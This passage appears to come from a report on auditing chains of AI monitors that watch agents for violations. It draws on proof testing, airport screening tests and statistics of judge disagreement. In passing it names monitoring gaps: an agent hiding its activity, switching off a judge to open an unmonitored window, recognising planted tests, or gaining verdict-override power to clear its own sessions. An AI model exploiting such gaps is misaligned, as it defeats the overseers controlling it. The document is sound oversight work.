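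Each rate in the product has to come from the cases that the previous stage passed on. A company that tests its second judge on a separate set of violations will get a different number, because the cases that the first judge flags tend to be more obvious. Averages also hide differences between kinds of violation. If half of the violations are blatant and half subtle, both judges might catch every blatant one, while the first flags 80% of the subtle ones and the second confirms 60% of those. With the other rates as before, 63% of blatant violations would end in a stop, but only 30% of subtle ones would, and the lower rate is the one that applies to an agent that hides what it is doing.

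Testing each stage separately helps find the weak one, but it is a poor way to judge how reliable the whole chain is. If five stages each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the chain works about 77% of the time. Sending cases through the whole chain measures its overall success rate directly and also catches faults between stages, such as a judge that writes its verdict in a format the credential service can't read.

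### How many cases it takes

If a chain stops all twenty planted violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it stops at least 86% of violations. A chain that stops 86% would still stop all twenty about one time in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. In general, n successes in n trials support a rate of at least 0.05^(1/n) at the same confidence level.

| Successes without a failure | Lowest rate supported at 95% confidence |
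|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A quick approximation is that after n successes the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n.

Even a chain that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of achieving the required 59 straight successes. After one failure, the auditor needs 92 successes in 93 tests to support the same 95%. A company may not simply restart the count, since anyone who restarts often enough will eventually get 59 straight successes. If it repairs the fault, a new count is fair because the chain has changed, but the report should still include the earlier failure.

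Measuring a mediocre stop rate also takes a large sample. If 18 of 40 planted violations end in a stop, the estimated rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%. With 400 tests and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 50%. TSA's headquarters office ran 280 tests of a single scenario involving explosive devices in carry-on bags, and its rules require it to report a confidence interval with every detection rate.

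The arithmetic assumes independent trials. Running 59 copies of one planted session is closer to running a single trial, because a judge that catches the first copy will probably catch the rest. The cases need to differ in tools, wording, timing and type of violation, and the bound applies only to that mixture of cases.

Time is also a constraint. One planted case a night yields 299 results after about ten months, and by then the company will have replaced some of the models and changed the rules, so the results describe a chain that no longer exists. The auditor can run hundreds of cases in a night if a machine carries out the stop, but if a person does, 300 extra alerts would swamp the duty officer and change the response rate the auditor is trying to measure. A practical compromise is for the auditor to run many cases through the automated stages, receive the last alert for most of them,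 and let a smaller random share go all the way to the officer. A company that claims 99% for a chain with a person in it should have to explain how it got that number.

### Changing a verdict and disconnecting a monitor

When a planted violation isn't stopped, either the judge missed it or the judge caught it but no action followed. Two interventions show which occurred and also test parts of the graph that planted cases may never reach.

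In the first intervention, the auditor runs two copies of a harmless session and changes the session judge's verdict from "no violation" to "violation" in one of them, keeping everything else the same. If the credential service revokes the keys in that copy only, the verdict controls the action. If both copies continue, the verdict has no effect, even if the company's diagram shows one. The auditor needs to run several pairs because other things can stop a session. If 27 of 30 altered sessions stop and one of the 30 unaltered ones does, changing the verdict raises the share of sessions that stop by about 87 percentage points.

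The auditor also makes the reverse change, taking a planted violation that the session judge has caught and changing the verdict to "no violation". If the session still stops, another monitor has its own path to the enforcement point, which is good. In the example company, the second judge would fail this test whenever the session judge ignored its reports.

Changing only the verdict can mislead if someone later in the chain reads the reasons. A duty officer would be right to reject a report that concludes "violation" after two paragraphs explaining why the session was harmless. The auditor should therefore replace the whole report when a person or another judge will read it. The power to alter verdicts is also dangerous, because an agent that obtained it could clear its own sessions. HSE expects plants to authorise, secure, record and review every override of a safety system. Permission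 to alter a verdict needs at least as much protection and should expire when the test ends.

The second intervention is to disconnect a monitor and see whether the work halts or continues. The settled practice in industrial safety is for equipment to fail safe. HSE recommends valves that move to their safe position when they lose signal or power, such as valves that a spring closes unless air pressure holds them open. By the same principle, an agent's keys should stop working when the judge goes offline. OpenAI says Control Room follows this principle, and disconnecting it for a few test jobs would show whether it does.

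Shutting a monitor down tests only the simplest failure. A monitor can also respond too late, return an answer that nothing can parse, or keep running after its log feed has stopped. The last fault is the worst, because a judge that receives an empty record may well return "no violation", and the dashboard will then show no problems. Plant engineers faced the same problem with electrical signals. Many of their instruments send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current of zero means that the wire has broken. A chain of monitors can get the same protection if the enforcement point requires a fresh "no violation" for each stretch of work, together with the number of log entries that the judge read. The auditor can test this protection by cutting off the logs and leaving the judge running.

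The test result should include how long the system takes to detect that the judge has stopped. If the credential service checks every five minutes that the judge is running, an agent that acts every ten seconds can complete up to 30 unmonitored actions before it loses its keys. An agent able to switch off the judge could create this gap deliberately.

If the chain halts on every disconnection, an outage of one monitor stops all the work that depends on it, and engineers who lose several nights to a faulty judge will look for a way around it. A company may reasonably choose to let low-risk work continue for a few minutes. The auditor needs to know that somebody made this choice and that the chain behaves as they chose.

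### The proof tests of industrial safety systems

Chemical plants have long relied on safety systems that can go unused for years. A typical safety trip has a sensor that reads the pressure, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve that closes when the pressure is too high. If the valve has rusted open, nobody finds out until the pressure rises. Plants therefore run proof tests. *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) cites the industry standard's definition of such a test as one "performed to detect dangerous hidden failures", so that a repair can return the system to as-new condition or close to it.

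A full proof test runs from the sensor to the final valve. According to Green and Bell, the tester manipulates the input to imitate dangerous conditions and checks whether the output device responds correctly within the expected time. The tester also cuts the signal and the supplies to confirm that the system fails safely. The record must show how the tester found the equipment and how they left it. This matters for AI audits because a team that tidies up its permissions the day before the auditor arrives destroys the evidence of how the chain was running before.

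The part of the system that carries out a stop deserves the most suspicion. HSE observes that actuators, the devices that close the valve or cut the power, are frequently the least reliable part of a system. Companies that publish the accuracy of their judges but nothing about their stops have tested the detection end instead.

How often to test follows from a short calculation. Suppose silent faults appear at a rate λ and a test every T months finds and repairs them. A fault can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it begins halfway through and lasts for T/2. The function is therefore broken for a share of the time of about

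λT/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the two usual interpretations of this number: the average probability that the function cannot respond when needed, and the average share of time it is down. With a failure rate λ of 2% a month and a test interval T of six months, the result is 0.02 × 6 / 2 = 6%. Green and Bell state the underlying approximation for λT below 0.1. Here λT is 0.12, but the exact figure is 5.8%, so the approximation is still close. Monthly tests would reduce the result to 1%.

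Between tests, the chance of a hidden fault rises steadily from near zero to about 11%, so the average understates the risk late in the interval. Anyone who knows the timetable can wait until then, which is a reason to vary the test dates.

A company can estimate the failure rate, λ, from its own tests by dividing the number of failures by the total operating time. Green and Bell use this method and consider it adequate when there are more than ten failures. If a company has 50 separate stop paths and finds 12 silent faults in a year, λ is 12 faults divided by 600 path-months, or 2% per path per month.

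Testing one part thoroughly doesn't make up for neglecting another. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented failure rates to calculate how likely a valve is to fail when needed, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. With that test alone, the chance is 3.2%. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals some of the possible faults and cuts the chance to 1.5%. Even doing this every hour would not bring it below 1.4%, because the remaining faults show up only in the full test. Similarly, a company could test its judges every day and still not know that the credential service had lost its permission to revoke keys.

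HSE also gives a rule of thumb that makes half-yearly testing look too infrequent for AI agents. The rate of real emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1, so that testing reveals a fault before an emergency does. If a chain faces one real violation a month and is tested every six months, the product is 6, and operators would probably first notice a broken stop when a real violation got through. Weekly tests would lower the product to about 0.2, and daily tests to about 0.03.

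The formula fits software only loosely because it assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, as they do when parts wear out. A stop path in software usually breaks because somebody changed something. If each monthly release has a 2% chance of breaking the path, testing right after every release would find the fault within hours, while half-yearly tests would leave it in place for about three months on average. A chain of monitors therefore needs a test after each change of model, permission or log format, and tests at random times to catch unreported changes. OpenAI included regular automated security testing among the measures it set out after the Hugging Face breach, which at least suits how often such systems change.

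Industrial plants cannot always carry out the full test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists parts that a test would destroy, such as canisters of explosion suppressant, and others that nobody can test in the usual way while the plant is running. The trade magazine Operations Engineer says that testing from end to end with the system out of service is ideal but may rarely be achievable. An AI company has the same difficulty with an order that halts all of its models at once. It can test the order on a small part of its machines, but it should then say that nobody has tested the full halt.

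In the standards' table that Green and Bell reproduce, the lowest of four safety levels allows a protective function to fail in at most one emergency in ten. The chain in the worked example fails in more than five in ten. Even the lowest level is hard to reach when the chain includes a person, because HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. That error rate alone reaches the limit, before counting any machine failures.

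### Threat images and undercover testers at airports

Airports plant test cases in two very different ways. In one, called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. This gives screeners practice with threats they almost never see and measures each screener's hit rate. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

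*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies that found rates of about 80% and 90%.

In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got fake weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The checkpoints' detection rate in these tests was about 4%, and with 70 trials, the true rate is very unlikely to be above 12%.

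The undercover tests don't show that the true rate for projected images is 4%. The two results come from different countries and years, and the undercover teams set out to beat the system, while the software picks its images from a library. The two kinds of test also cover different parts of the process. A projected-image test starts when the image appears on the screen and ends when the screener presses a button. An undercover tester has to pass the metal detector, the X-ray and the pat-down, and counts as caught only if somebody finds the item. In 2015, one tester set off an alarm at the metal detector, but the officer who patted him down to resolve the alarm missed the fake bomb taped to his back and cleared him. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) records that when the department's inspector general tested 20 airports again in 2017, the failures involved people, technology and procedures.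 Projected images could have revealed only some of these failures.

Auditors of AI monitors face the same choice. Inserting a prepared record into the judge's queue resembles threat image projection. It takes little effort and measures the judge well, but it doesn't test whether a monitor would have covered the session at all, and it usually stops at the verdict. Running a live session that actually logs in to a decoy server resembles sending a person through the checkpoint. A company that reports a catch rate should say which method it used.

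Even good tests achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA's testers submitted nine weaknesses to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. GAO found that the process had formally resolved none of them and sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Records can also go missing. An earlier GAO report in the series, *Aviation Security* (2016), found that airports' results from projected images were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. A failed test of an AI chain should open a repair task with a named owner and a deadline, and the auditor should repeat the failed case once the owner reports the fault fixed.

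### When planted cases differ from real ones

All the measurements so far come from planted cases. They apply to real violations only as far as the two are alike, and airport research shows that planted cases can look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% either had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

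Such flaws could inflate the hit rate, although the study doesn't establish by how much. If screeners caught all the flawed images, an overall rate of 88% would imply about 82% for the realistic ones. The researchers also raise a worse possibility, that screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. A judge model that the company retrains on planted cases could learn to do the same, and its score would then rise while its ability to catch real break-ins stayed the same or fell.

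The proof-test formula has the same weakness. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen note that it assumes tests are run under the same conditions as a real emergency. They call this and the formula's other assumptions unrealistic, though realistic enough in some cases.

Planting test cases can also change the detection rate being measured. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and one purpose of projected images is to make them less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a series of experiments on visual search, examines whether such probes improve the detection of rare targets. If they do, a duty officer who receives a planted alert every night may be more attentive than one who receives none. The measured rate would then hold only while the planting continues, which is a reason never to stop it. A judge model with fixed weights and no memory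 of earlier sessions shouldn't change in this way.

Test recognition is a more serious worry with AI models because they can pick up cues that the test's human writer doesn't notice, such as file names that are a little too tidy. A judge might flag a planted session because it looks staged, which inflates the result, or dismiss it as an exercise, which lowers the result. The monitored agent can also recognise a test. If the auditor leaves a tempting password where a real agent will find it, the agent may suspect a trap and behave well, leaving no violation for the chain to catch. Scripted agents avoid this problem because they commit the violation regardless, but their sessions may look less natural to the judge.

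An auditor can test whether the judge model recognizes planted sessions by mixing 50 of them with 50 real ones, removing the labels, and asking a separate copy of the model to say which are which. Guessing would produce 59 or more correct answers only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the model can tell the two apart. The model's stated reasons may help to identify the cue, and the auditor can then rewrite the cases and try again. A score near 50 is weaker evidence that the model can't tell them apart, because it might notice the difference and not report it.

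The best test cases are adapted from real incidents, with the names changed and the dangerous parts replaced by decoys, provided the incidents aren't already in the judge's training data. But real incidents cover only the violations that somebody caught. To cover other violations, the auditor depends on the imagination of the people who write the cases, and should hire some who have broken into systems professionally.

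## What disagreement between judges proves by itself

An auditor knows the correct verdict on a planted case, but often nobody knows it for a real session. The auditor can still learn something, without trusting either judge, by having two judges examine the same sessions and counting how often they disagree.

### The two-judge bound

Suppose two judges each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 100 sessions. A lenient judge flags 10 sessions as violations. A strict judge flags those 10 and 60 more. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of the 60 sessions where they differ, so together they make at least 60 errors. At least one of them must therefore have made 30 or more errors, and so is at most 70% accurate.

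In general, if two judges disagree on D of Q cases, at least one has an accuracy of at most

1 − D/(2Q).

The judges make exactly D + 2S errors in total, where S is the number of cases that both get wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same relation for error rates in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). The auditor can count D but not S, so the bound describes the best case. If both judges also missed the same ten violations, they made 80 errors in total, and at least one of them is at most 60% accurate.

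The bound is not very informative when violations are rare. In the earlier example of a four-layer chain, neighbouring layers disagreed on 50 of 1,000 sessions, so at least one layer in each pair was at most 97.5% accurate. If 25 of the 1,000 sessions were real violations, a judge that never flags anything would also be 97.5% accurate. A company should therefore set separate accuracy requirements for violations and for harmless sessions.

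Both judges also have to examine the same sessions. In most chains the second judge receives only what the first one flagged, so nobody sees where the two would disagree about the rest. To count these disagreements, the auditor can run both judges on a random sample of all sessions and hide each judge's reasoning from the other.

### The no-knowledge alarm

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm extends this reasoning to separate requirements for violations and harmless sessions. Suppose the company requires each judge to be right about more than half of each. Nobody knows how many of the 100 sessions were violations, so for each possible number from 0 to 100, the auditor works out which scores the judges could have had, given their verdicts. The alarm fires if none of these numbers would allow every judge to meet both requirements.

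The lenient judge flagged only 10 sessions, so it can have caught more than half of the violations only if there were at most 19. The strict judge cleared only 30, so it can have cleared more than half of the harmless sessions only if there were at most 59 of them, and therefore at least 41 violations among the 100 sessions. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one judge has failed.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) applies the alarm to 281 answers that the language model PaLM 2 gave to arithmetic problems. Three other models judged whether each answer was correct. Mistral Large called 27 answers incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo called 234 incorrect. Mistral Large could have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo could have accepted more than half of the correct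 answers only if at least 188 answers were incorrect. These conditions can't both hold, so the alarm fires. It would still fire if the required share were only 27% instead of more than half.

These two judges disagreed on 209 answers, so by the two-judge bound, at least one of them judged no more than 62.8% of the answers correctly. According to the answer key, which the alarm doesn't use, Mistral Large judged 24.6% correctly and GPT-4 Turbo 82.6%. The bound was correct but well above Mistral Large's actual accuracy, because the two judges shared 26 errors and Mistral Large made most of the rest.

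So far the alarm has used only each judge's totals, which can hide a disagreement. Two judges who each flag 50 of 100 sessions have the same total even if they flagged opposite halves. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a fuller version that also compares the verdicts case by case. In the four-layer example, every layer flagged 25 sessions, so the totals raise no alarm. But no two layers flagged the same session, so no two can each have caught more than half of the violations. The case-by-case version would detect this, provided there was at least one violation.

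### How to read an alarm

The alarm never fires when every judge has met the requirement. The possibilities the auditor checks include the true number of violations together with the judges' true scores, so the auditor would find at least one possibility in which every judge passes. This guarantee covers only the cases examined. A judge that is usually good can still do badly on a particular set of 100 sessions, so a claim about its general ability also needs statistics.

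The alarm cannot identify the faulty judge. In the example with 60 disagreements, the lenient judge could be perfect and the strict one 40% accurate, or the other way round, or both could be 70% accurate. Adding a third judge and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably identify the faulty judge either. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87 of PaLM 2's answers "incorrect" that Mistral Large and the third judge, Claude Haiku, labelled "correct". GPT-4 Turbo was right on 72 of them.

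More than one judge may also have failed. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of the 44 correct answers, so it missed the requirement too, although less badly than Mistral Large. Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude Haiku, which met the requirement, raised no alarm because their totals were compatible with both judges passing.

A person can find out which judge is better by checking only the disagreements. Suppose that in the 60 disputed sessions, the strict judge was wrong 45 times and the lenient one 15 times. The lenient judge is then 30 percentage points more accurate over all 100 sessions, because in each of the other 40 both were right or both were wrong. A person would have to check some of those 40 as well to estimate how accurate either judge is.

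All of this assumes that each question has a right answer, as the question of whether an agent logged in to a particular server does. But there may be no right answer to whether an agent behaved "suspiciously" unless the company has defined the word. Two judges could apply different reasonable definitions and set off the alarm even though neither malfunctioned. The alarm therefore proves only that no single answer key would let all the judges pass.

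Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) wants researchers to apply the same test to human experts. He notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that experts agreed on about 80% of the cases in MT-Bench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. Two experts who differ on 20% of cases cannot both be more than 90% accurate, by the two-judge bound. An answer key from such experts is therefore just one more judge when running the alarm. If the alarm fires only after the auditor adds the key, the errors may be in the key.

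### An error in a published example

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. For each pair of chatbot answers, GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, voting as a group, chose answer A, answer B or a tie. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. He claims that the alarm fires if each grader is required to be more than 50% accurate on each of the three kinds of case.

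It doesn't. Suppose the correct answers were 7 A, 13 B and 5 ties. The graders could then have scored as follows:

| Grader's totals (A, B, tie) | Right on A | Right on B | Right on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 10 | 5 of 7 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 5 |
| 4, 18, 3 | 4 of 7 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 5 |

Both graders meet the requirement on every kind of case. The remaining verdicts also fit, since the five mistaken ties in the first row can be the two A cases and three B cases that this grader missed. This possibility is also consistent with the paper's case-by-case votes. One such possibility is enough to keep the alarm from firing, and the alarm would fire only if the requirement were above two-thirds.

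The companion paper on disagreeing experts claims that the alarm fires at any requirement above 46%, which is wrong for the same reason. Its example is a hypothetical key of 8 A, 9 B and 8 ties. With that key, the two graders can't both pass at 50%, but the alarm fires only if this is true of every possible key.

The papers are also inconsistent about which grader gave which totals. The table captions in the alarm paper attribute the totals 5, 10 and 10 to GPT-4, but its discussion of those tables and the companion paper attribute them to the benchmark's creators. The companion paper's list of cases gives GPT-4 totals of 5, 18 and 2, which match neither set. At 50%, the alarm does not go off under any of these versions.

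Both graders did fall short when Corrada-Emmanuel compared them with the majority of human experts. One was right on only 1 of 4 A cases, and the other on only 1 of 7 ties. So his conclusion about the graders is true, but their votes don't prove it. The two-judge bound applies here but is weak. The graders disagreed on 9 of 25 cases, so at least one was at most 82% accurate. Their actual accuracies were 56% and 60%.

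The mistake is in the example and does not affect the method. It also shows that anyone with the totals can check an alarm by hand, using only arithmetic, whereas checking a judge's verdict may take another judge. In that limited sense the alarm ends the regress of monitors, but it tests only whether the verdicts are consistent with each other, not whether they are right about the sessions.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

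A company will usually want to know how accurate its judges are, not just the ceiling on their accuracy. Some methods can estimate this without an answer key, but they have to assume something about how the judges' errors are related. They usually assume that the errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely.

Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979 to estimate how accurately doctors read medical charts when nobody had established the correct diagnoses. The method starts with a provisional answer key, such as the majority vote, and scores each doctor against it. It then draws up a new key that gives the better doctors more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

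Platanios and colleagues show that with three judges and independent errors, a formula is enough. Let s be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If a₁₂ is the share of cases on which judges 1 and 2 agree, independence implies 2a₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂. The three pairs of judges give three such equations, and solving them gives

s₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

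Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The formula gives s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 90%. The other two accuracies follow in the same way. The only other assumption is that the judges do better than chance, because otherwise s₁ = −0.8 would fit equally well.

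Suppose instead that two of the judges are copies of a single model that is 60% accurate, and the third is 90% accurate with errors independent of theirs. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge on 58% of cases. From these agreement rates, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for the third judge. The best judge is ranked last because the formula counts the copies' agreement as evidence that they are right.

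Two perfect judges and one that is 58% accurate would produce the same pattern of votes, and their errors really would be independent, since perfect judges make none. Only information from outside the votes can distinguish the two situations.

In practice, errors are seldom independent. Platanios and colleagues tested the formula on three classifiers from NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as rivers and animals. The formula's estimates differed from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values, even though NELL's designers had worked to make the classifiers err independently.

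The same researchers also tried a looser method, which finds the error rates that fit the observed agreement with as little dependence between errors as possible. With four NELL classifiers, its estimates were off by only about 0.5 points on average. They were less accurate when the task was matching passages of a novel to readers' brain scans, off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. These results suggest that agreement can be quite informative when the classifiers use different evidence. But the looser method would also give wrong error rates for the two copies, because assuming no dependence fits their votes perfectly.

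The formula has another weakness when violations are rare. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call it incorrect because it multiplies overall error rates, when the judges' errors should be treated as independent among violations and among harmless cases separately. It may be fairer to say that the formula's assumption is stricter than it looks, but the consequences are serious either way. For example, suppose three judges never raise a false alarm and each miss half of the violations, independently of one another. If one session in ten is a violation, each judge errs on 5% of sessions, and any two agree on 95%. From that agreement rate, the formula estimates each judge's error rate at 2.6%. A company that knew all the errors were misses would then conclude that each judge catches 74% of violations, when it catches 50%.

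Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues describe an exact solution that treats the two kinds of case separately. It still leaves two mirror-image answers, and somebody has to choose between them. The solution assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and it can sometimes show that they were not. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) explains that the true rates on any finite test are fractions, so if the solution contains a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction, the errors were not independent. In one trial the result was an imaginary number. Passing this check doesn't show that the errors were independent, and the two copies would pass it.

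Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they assess diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects with certainty. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood tend to fail on the same patients. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring this can bias accuracy estimates, and recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones are likely to err together. But researchers often can't tell whether such dependence exists, as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. An auditor of AI judges can at least ask which models the judges were built from and what data they were trained on.

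Dawid and Skene's method has had mixed results with language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the answer key. On one set of pairs, the method chose the right answer 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote among the models. On another, it scored 89.5% and the vote 88.7%. Kohli attributes the poorer result to judges that make the same mistakes. The method's estimates may still help in deciding which judge to examine first, but they don't check the judges' answers against the facts.

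### When the judges agree

If the judges agree on every case, no alarm based on their votes can fire, because the correct answers could match their verdicts, which would make every judge perfect. This is true for any number of judges, however high the company sets its requirement.

Shared errors are common enough for this to matter. Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Haiku unanimously accepted 33 of PaLM 2's answers, and 15 of those were wrong. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

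A company can also silence the alarm without improving its judges. In the PaLM 2 example, only the comparison between Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo raised an alarm. Dropping Mistral Large would have been sensible, since it was by far the worst of the three, but the remaining pair would then have raised no alarm even though GPT-4 Turbo still failed the requirement. Retraining the judges on one another's verdicts or moving them all to the same underlying model could have a similar effect. If disagreement suddenly falls, the auditor should check what changed and whether the judges have become more accurate or only more alike.

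The votes also contain no information about what happens after a verdict. The alarm is itself a monitor, so it needs a path to an enforcement point too.

There is a good case for making the disagreement alarm binding because, unlike most monitors, it fires only when a requirement has been missed or the question has no single right answer. Both are reasons to stop relying on the judges. For example, when the alarm fires, the credential service could stop accepting an automated "no violation" verdict as grounds for renewing any agent's keys until a person has reviewed the disputed sessions.

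## Checking verdicts against human labels and outside records

A person who reviews only disputed sessions will miss any violation that every judge cleared. To find such violations, somebody has to compare the chain's passing verdicts with blind human labels or outside records.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The auditor starts with a complete list of agent runs over a fixed period. The list should come from the job scheduler or the credential service, because the monitors' log omits runs they never covered. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which labels expressions of grievance in text, similarly fixes its population of sentences before its dictionary scores any of them. After the period ends, a random number generator picks the runs to check, and the team that operates the chain has no say in the choice.

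The labellers receive the raw records in random order, without verdicts, scores or reasons, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to approve it. A session that the chain stopped breaks off mid-task, so an attentive labeller can still guess that something flagged it. To make this harder, the auditor can delete the stop messages and mix in sessions that ended abruptly for other reasons, leaving these extra sessions out of the count.

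Blind labelling also has weaknesses. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, notes that labellers working without support tire, overlook details and refine their standards as they go. She recommends that people decide which specific pieces of information matter before a model helps look for them. For a sample of agent runs, deciding what matters means asking specific questions, such as whether the agent used a password that was not provided in its assignment.

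### Why flagged runs cannot reveal misses

Checking only flagged runs doesn't show how many violations a chain misses. Suppose the judge at the end of a chain has given verdicts on 50,000 runs and flagged 2,000 of them, or 4%. If people check 1,000 flagged runs and confirm 750, the company learns that about three in four flags are right, but it learns nothing about the 48,000 unflagged runs. The chain catches every violation if none of those runs contain one, but only 3% if they all do, and the labellers' results would be the same in both cases.

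A random draw from all 50,000 runs doesn't have this problem. Suppose people label 1,000 such runs and find that the judge missed 25 violations and raised 10 false alarms:

| | People found a violation | People found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the run | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge passed the run | 25 | 935 | 960 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

The judge was right about 965 of the 1,000 runs, so the company could truthfully advertise 96.5% accuracy. But it caught only 30 of the 55 violations, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 68%. The calculation of how many violations end in a stop should use the catch rate. In the earlier example, the first judge flagged 90% of the violations it saw, and 45% of all violations ended in a stop. If it had flagged 55%, only about 28% would have.

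### Correcting the chain's own figure

The labels alone put the violation rate at 5.5%. An auditor can make this estimate somewhat more precise by also using the judge's verdicts on the runs that nobody labelled. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Count a violation as 1 and anything else as 0, for both the people and the judge. Then

violation rate = (judge's flag rate on all runs) + (average of human label minus judge's verdict in the sample).

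Each miss contributes +1 to the second term, each false alarm −1, and each agreement 0. The correction is therefore (25 − 10)/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate is 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%.

The two methods give the same answer here because exactly 4% of the labelled runs happened to be flagged, the same share as in the whole population. If the sample had by chance included 60 flagged runs instead of 40, and the judge had erred at the same rates, the estimate from the labels alone would have been about 7%. The corrected estimate would have been about 5%, which is closer to the truth.

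The interval depends on two variances. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and the differences between people and judge have a variance of 0.035 − 0.015² = 0.0348. The standard error is

√(0.0384/50,000 + 0.0348/1,000) = 0.60 percentage points,

so the 95% interval is 5.5% ± 1.2 points. The labels alone have a standard error of √(0.055 × 0.945/1,000) = 0.72 points, which gives ± 1.4. The judge alone would have given 4% ± 0.2 points, a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

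Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 labels. Applying the judge to five million runs instead of 50,000 would still leave the interval at about ± 1.2 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a related limit in benchmarks scored by language models, where disagreement between judges adds an error that adding test items cannot remove.

Another correction uses the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimates. The simplest version calculates the violation rate as the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. With the numbers above, (4 − 1.06)/(54.5 − 1.06) again gives 5.5%. A company can use this correction even during weeks when nobody labels anything, but the result will be wrong if the agents have started committing violations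 that are harder to spot since the rates were measured.

### How few labels a judge can save

In the example, the judge's verdicts are worth about as much as 460 extra labels. One might hope that a better method would save far more, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a ceiling. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If the labelled runs are a uniform random sample and the method treats the judge as a black box, no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

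1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number, however many runs the judge reads. Here ρ² is about 0.39, so the ceiling is 1.63. Giving the judge's verdicts a weight of 0.71 instead of 1 gets close to this ceiling and narrows the interval to ± 1.1 points.

Their main theorem applies when a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the behaviour of the system it judges. In that case ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. They had in mind new models that outperform the older models judging them, but the proof requires only yes-or-no scores, and they list safety tests among the settings it covers. The condition is easy to meet when violations are rare. For example, a system that behaves properly in 99.9% of its runs outscores any judge that makes more than one mistake in 1,000 verdicts.

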